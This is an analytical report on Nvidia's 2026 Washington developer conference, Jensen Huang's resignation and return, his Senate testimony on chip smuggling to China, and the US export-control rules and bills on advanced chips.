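Many opponents of a pause also want better terms, but they want to keep building while they negotiate. Schmidt (2026) argues in *No Free Ride*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, that communities shouldn't have to choose between refusing growth and accepting it on any terms. The American Infrastructure Alliance wants to write standards with state and local officials in 2027. Others argue that a pause would let China and other rivals catch up.

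Bernstein and Bloom have the better argument about bargaining power. Developers who once demanded tax breaks now offer concessions, and one promised a record $110 million for schools and amenities near a proposed site in Maryland. But local politicians put that project on hold, which suggests that a generous offer may not be enough. Bernstein and Bloom partly anticipate this when they describe opposition to data centers as a proxy for distrust of AI and the companies behind it. They want any deal to include rules on AI safety and help for displaced workers, which would make a deal much harder to finish quickly.

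Slaiman's warning that jobs will move elsewhere is a strong objection to a pause in one state but a weaker one to a national pause, though companies could still build abroad. The effect on factories would depend on how long a pause lasted. Waiting times for large transformers and switchgear are approaching four years, so manufacturers could fill existing orders during a short pause. A long pause would remove the orders they need to justify new American plants.

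## Why Washington mattered: Congress, the White House and export controls

Washington uses export controls to decide which countries may buy Nvidia's chips. These rules require a license to sell certain advanced chips to certain countries or buyers. States and counties can stop a data center, but they have no say over chip exports. When GTC DC opened, Nvidia was making its case to Washington about factories and jobs. Congressional leaders were close to writing stricter export limits into law, and committees in both chambers were investigating the company over whether restricted chips had already reached China.

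### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, and returned 11 days later. The day before he resigned, IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that senior lawmakers in both parties were pressing for tighter controls and citing allegations about him.

The allegations relevant to the inquiries concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, and Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of connections to Chinese intelligence. Lawmakers want to know whether the relationship put sensitive information at risk and whether Megaspeed passed restricted chips to Chinese users.

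Jensen Huang denies wrongdoing on both points. In his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says he never gave Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. He also says that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that the US government never briefed him to warn him about Alice Huang.

Colette Kress, the finance chief, ran Nvidia while Jensen Huang was gone. The board at first rejected Huang's offer to return, according to *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump intervention* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). On Sunday, November 22, President Trump wrote on social media that he hoped the company would take Huang back. The next day, after talks with Huang and input from senior government officials, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after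 unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026).

The board said it was satisfied with Huang's "candor and ability to lead". That may be true, but the timing suggests that the president's wishes also had some effect. Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure the board about his return. The same administration decides on Nvidia's export licenses, which gave the directors good reason to consider its wishes.

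Trump said that, according to the attorney general, officials had found nothing to show that Huang had broken the law, and that taking him back would not endanger national security. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on December 3 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. These statements describe what officials had found so far, and Trump urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of whether it had complied with export controls.

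### The week of the conference

| Date | At GTC DC | Outside the conference |
|---|---|---|
| November 30 | Workshops | Nvidia expands its export compliance program |
| December 1 | Manufacturing announcement; four vice presidents present | Huang answers two House committees behind closed doors |
| December 2 | Huang appears unannounced | Huang is between hearings |
| December 3 | Last day | Huang testifies in public before the Senate Banking Committee |

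The most important part of the November 30 program is Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI computers) outside the United States. It also promised to keep checking in person that products were where they were supposed to be.

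Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data center GPUs at the time, a small number for Nvidia. The 200-megawatt campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's example would hold about 84,000, and Foxconn plans to produce nearly 36,000 a month in Houston. The tool also depends on customers' cooperation, which smugglers have no reason to give, although investigators could start with customers that can't account for their chips. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept the tool.

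Nvidia also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president for global intelligence. Both will report to Huang, as will the existing chief security officer. The compliance officer will also report to the board, which had recently set up an export control committee. This second reporting line matters because lawmakers are questioning Huang's judgment.

On December 1 Ian Buck gave the keynote while Huang was with the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on China. Mollman and Feldman put the session at more than 11 hours. A headline accompanying Caixin's *黄仁勋缺席华盛顿GTC 英伟达宣布聚焦美国本土制造与太空算力合作* (2026) gives the length as nine hours, and the difference may depend on whether breaks are counted. Either way, Huang could not have given an afternoon keynote.

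He turned up at the conference the next morning anyway. "Great to be back," he said, before promoting new AI infrastructure (Betz, *Jensen Huang makes surprise appearance at Nvidia developer conference*, 2026). He also defended open models, which anyone can download, and urged the industry to put national security first (Dille, *Jensen Huang calls for stronger government partnership in surprise conference appearance*, 2026). At a normal GTC he spends up to two hours on stage introducing products (AFP, *Between hearings, Huang makes return to Nvidia stage*, 2026), but his surprise appearance in Washington was partly about relations with the government.

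### What came up at the Senate hearing

Huang conceded the main factual point early on December 3. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee. He said the smuggling happened after manufacturers had built Nvidia's chips into computers and sold the computers to data centers and cloud companies.

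Huang's denial was narrower than it may have sounded. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. That would be true even if many chips had reached China, as long as Nvidia hadn't suspected the buyers. The senators' questions were therefore largely about what the company knew and how carefully it had checked its buyers.

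Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked how Nvidia oversees companies that rent out computing power, possibly to users linked to China's military. Huang answered that those users were "not my customers" and that identifying the end user was a real problem. Nvidia's reliance on middlemen partly supports his answer. But Nvidia estimates in its accounts how much of its sales to Taiwanese customers is for end customers in the United States and Europe, so it knows something about its end users.

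Republicans were at least as hostile as Democrats. Katie Britt of Alabama said Huang's mistakes looked like arrogance rather than naivety. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska asked whether Huang had misled his board about his personal relationships. Huang said he had not volunteered the information and that the directors had not asked until recently. Ricketts told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say." Some lawmakers accused Huang of lying about chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

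American production and jobs came up only briefly in the opening statements. Huang's written testimony has one sentence about production: "We are bringing advanced technology manufacturing back to the United States." He also wrote that Nvidia employs thousands of Americans, but he did not mention the 300,000 manufacturing jobs, any supplier's factory or the $500 billion pledge.

Scott mentioned jobs once in his opening statement, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). He said the country wanted American companies to "lead the world, create jobs, and drive growth", but that compliance was not optional when their technology affected national security. He welcomed economic success but treated it as irrelevant to that obligation. Press accounts of the questioning also focus on smuggling, sales to China and Huang's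 credibility.

### The inquiries still open

Huang's testimony did not close any of the investigations:

- **The House.** The two committees that questioned Huang are looking at Nvidia's business dealings and his relationship with Alice Huang. Lawmakers also questioned Nvidia's general counsel that week and said his testimony differed from Huang's, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).
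- **The Senate.** The Banking Committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. Nvidia's directors, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could be next, according to Touchberry (2026), in *Rubio, Bessent, Nvidia board in crosshairs after Huang testimony*.
- **Federal investigators.** They are examining whether anyone unlawfully rerouted chips, according to Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*. The Commerce Department has also restricted seven Asian firms.
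- **Nvidia.** The company is reviewing its export compliance. A separate independent investigation concerns reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang.

The Senate inquiry is as much about the administration as about Nvidia. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit "and why our government let him do that". Democrats could be expected to ask this of a Republican administration, but the committee was ready to subpoena a Republican cabinet member even though its chairman, Scott, is also a Republican.

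### The rules on selling chips to China

In October 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to China. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world in tiers. The Trump administration said that May that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

The Trump administration then loosened the limits on chip sales to China. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell and two behind Vera Rubin.

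The 25% payment is large, but Nvidia can afford it. Suppose the company sells $100 million of H200s at its usual gross margin of about 75%. The chips cost roughly $25 million to make, and the government takes another $25 million. Nvidia keeps $50 million, before research and other running costs. Few hardware companies could give up a quarter of their revenue and still keep that much of it, which helps explain why Nvidia wants to sell in China even on these terms.

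A Chinese company that can't import a restricted chip may still be able to rent one in Malaysia or Singapore and use it over the internet. The rules on renting became much stricter on November 19, 2026, when BIS put an interim rule into force to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule in detail.

Under the new rule, a seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold works out like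 this:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data center can therefore serve Chinese companies with up to about 760 H200s before the license requirement applies. That is less than 1% of the GPUs on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, and it takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a service across connected sites. Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

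The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying companies headquartered in the US are exempt but must meet reporting requirements. A US cloud company can therefore still equip a data center in Malaysia much more easily than a local rival can. The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

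This probably matters more immediately to Nvidia than whether it can sell Blackwell chips in China. Caixin reported on November 30 that Nvidia had suspended supplies to Southeast Asia and that server and data center projects there were slowing. Specialist AI clouds also belong to the customer group whose spending with Nvidia had nearly tripled in a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule three days after Huang resigned. Morrison Foerster says it came amid global attention to chip diversion and expected pressure from Congress, though a rule this complicated must have been in preparation before then. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies don't normally point out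 that others wrote their rules, so the wording suggests some disagreement within the administration over chip policy, or at least a wish to make clear who was responsible.

### The bills in the defense package

Congress wants limits that a president can't loosen alone. Three bills were heading into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

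| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, with more oversight by Congress |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking for some chips |
| MATCH Act | Restricts China's access to equipment for making chips |

The push began well before Huang's resignation. Lawmakers moved to add the three measures to the defense bill in July 2026 (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By September, Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften them, according to Mills (*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). That month, Senate Democrats held a news conference about Trump's meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

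The scandal seems to have made the bills more likely to pass. Scott first signaled his support on December 3, the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the chip measures in the defense bill and needed only Scott's approval, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

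Trump could still veto the package. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that a veto was unlikely because the president wants the defense money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65%. He expected a bargain in which Trump keeps Huang at Nvidia and lawmakers get more control over chips. His estimate is one advocate's guess, and it looks low if the leaders' agreement holds.

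The Blackwell ban might cost Nvidia little at first. The administration was allowing sales of the H200 to China but not Blackwell, so the law would mostly keep existing policy and stop the president from changing it. The losses would come later, because without the ban Nvidia could hope for permission to sell Blackwell in China once it was older, as happened with the H200. An 18-month ban starting around the end of 2026 would last until mid-2028, when Blackwell chips will be worth much less.

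### What Nvidia, its critics and the administration wanted

In his written testimony, Huang gave three principles: the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, America should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers, and open models are important to American innovation. At the hearing he added that American companies should be able to sell older chips abroad when the government allows it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable".

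The dispute is mainly about what Chinese companies would do without Nvidia's older chips. If they would buy chips nearly as good from Chinese makers, a ban mainly gives those makers a protected market and the money to improve. If Chinese makers can't supply enough, each H200 sold to China adds computing power the country would not otherwise have, possibly for its military. Huang's first principle assumes something closer to the first case, and Britt's and Warren's objections assume something closer to the second. The hearing was mostly about smuggling and did not settle the question.

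Nvidia's public position had softened by then. In its November 30 announcement, the company said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips could go to countries of concern, and how many. It also supported legislation to give the remote access rule a stronger legal basis. Two months earlier, according to Mills, it had been trying to get Congress's limits removed from the defense bill. Nvidia may have changed its mind, or it may have accepted that it would lose and wanted some influence over the details.

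The administration had taken several positions at once. According to documents that Nash describes, it approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. It also helped Huang return to his job, but it issued the strictest rules yet on remote access. Matthew Middleton, a White House spokesman, told Newsweek that the policy had been "very consistent" and that the best chips must go to "U.S. SI innovators, not Chinese shell companies". That claim is hard to reconcile with the record since 2025, unless "consistent" refers only to the newest chips.

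### "Super intelligence" and reindustrialization

Middleton's "SI" was the administration's required term. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on September 29 that Trump had signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed their own accord. A photograph from that day shows Trump greeting Huang outside the West Wing.

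The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The deadline was November 28, two days before GTC DC opened. A week later, the term's meaning was still causing confusion and some federal agencies were still writing "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Trump has called people who don't use the new term "the enemy". On December 4 he said it was more accurate than "AI", though the technology might sometimes be "too super".

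The order applies to federal departments and agencies, so Nvidia is free to keep writing "AI". It switched to the president's term for GTC DC, before some of the agencies that were required to. Caixin described the conference theme as also including reindustrialization, and Buck's briefing combined the two ideas, both favorites of the administration, in one sentence.

Huang's written testimony to the Senate, by contrast, uses "AI" throughout and never "super intelligence". The hearing's official title also used "AI". The wording seems to have depended on the audience. Using the president's term has little downside for Nvidia and may please officials who decide on its licenses, but it would have sounded strange to senators who were asking whether the company was too close to the White House. The term also makes the economic claims a little harder to interpret, because it usually means something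 far more capable than the software behind Buck's numbers.

### How the October 2025 event compared

Manufacturing was already part of the message at the previous Washington conference. In his keynote on October 28, 2025, Huang said the first thing Trump had asked him for was to bring manufacturing back, for national security and jobs. He presented the Blackwell chips coming from Arizona as the result.

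Other parts of the 2026 program also built on earlier efforts. In 2025 Nvidia announced seven supercomputers for the Energy Department's laboratories and a $1 billion investment in Nokia to develop AI-based mobile networks. Colosseum 2.0 continues the work on mobile networks, and the 2026 training programs continue an interest in workers that Huang had shown when he planned a task force with Eric Schmidt. The 2025 GTC in Washington also had a political purpose, although Caixin presents the focus on policymakers as a change from earlier GTCs.

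Chip sales to China were also an issue in 2025. Trump met Xi in South Korea two days after the keynote, and said afterward that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips but not Blackwell. About five weeks later, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. Showing him American-made chips just before he made decisions about exports may have helped, but the conference shouldn't get the credit, since Huang had been arguing for sales to China all year and Trump had his own diplomatic reasons.

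The main changes in 2026 were who presented Nvidia's case and the figures they used. In 2025 the company's best-known figure could tell Trump's supporters that he had done what the president asked. In 2026 four vice presidents had to make the case without him, using job figures for each supplier and several national totals. Nvidia was also in a weaker position. Its shares reached a record high in October 2026, but by December 3 the company had lost more than $2 trillion in value, according to ABC News.

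### Was the jobs message a response to the crisis?

On December 1, the day its chief executive faced two congressional committees, Nvidia published good news about factories in many states. The company was in serious trouble with Congress, and the announcement could be read as an attempt to change the subject. The timing was useful, and the release gave lawmakers a local reason to think well of the company.

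However, most of the content predates the crisis. The production pledge dates from April 2025, and much of the factory news from July 2026. Nvidia published job estimates in mid-2026 and introduced the prefabricated data centers in October. The earlier event page, which listed Huang's keynote and had "AI" in the theme, probably dates from before the September 29 order, which came six weeks before he resigned. The training pilot with the electricians' union and the agreements with six colleges would also have been hard to arrange in the 18 days between his resignation and the opening of the conference.

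Nvidia also made little use of the jobs argument when the crisis was most acute. Huang's testimony would have been the obvious place for the figures if they had been a defense against the investigation, but he gave them only one general sentence. The company answered the allegations directly on November 30, with chip tracking, new compliance posts and a more cooperative position on export limits.

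The job figures in the release also have little bearing on the export dispute, so a senator could accept every one and still vote for all three bills. The 300,000 manufacturing jobs depend on investment in American data centers, which would continue if Nvidia sold nothing to China. Because chips are in short supply, some of those withheld from Chinese buyers could even go to American ones.

The crisis may still have affected the emphasis. Nvidia could have added the supplier-by-supplier job figures late, or made the summary more confident than the body of the release, because it badly needed support in Washington. Only earlier drafts would show that. But Nvidia had expected to spend the week promoting American factories, and it had little reason to stop when its chief executive got into trouble. The jobs argument is also better suited to another of its problems, public opposition to data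 centers, which threatens the American sales that account for most of its business. On that subject, lawmakers do care how many people the industry employs.
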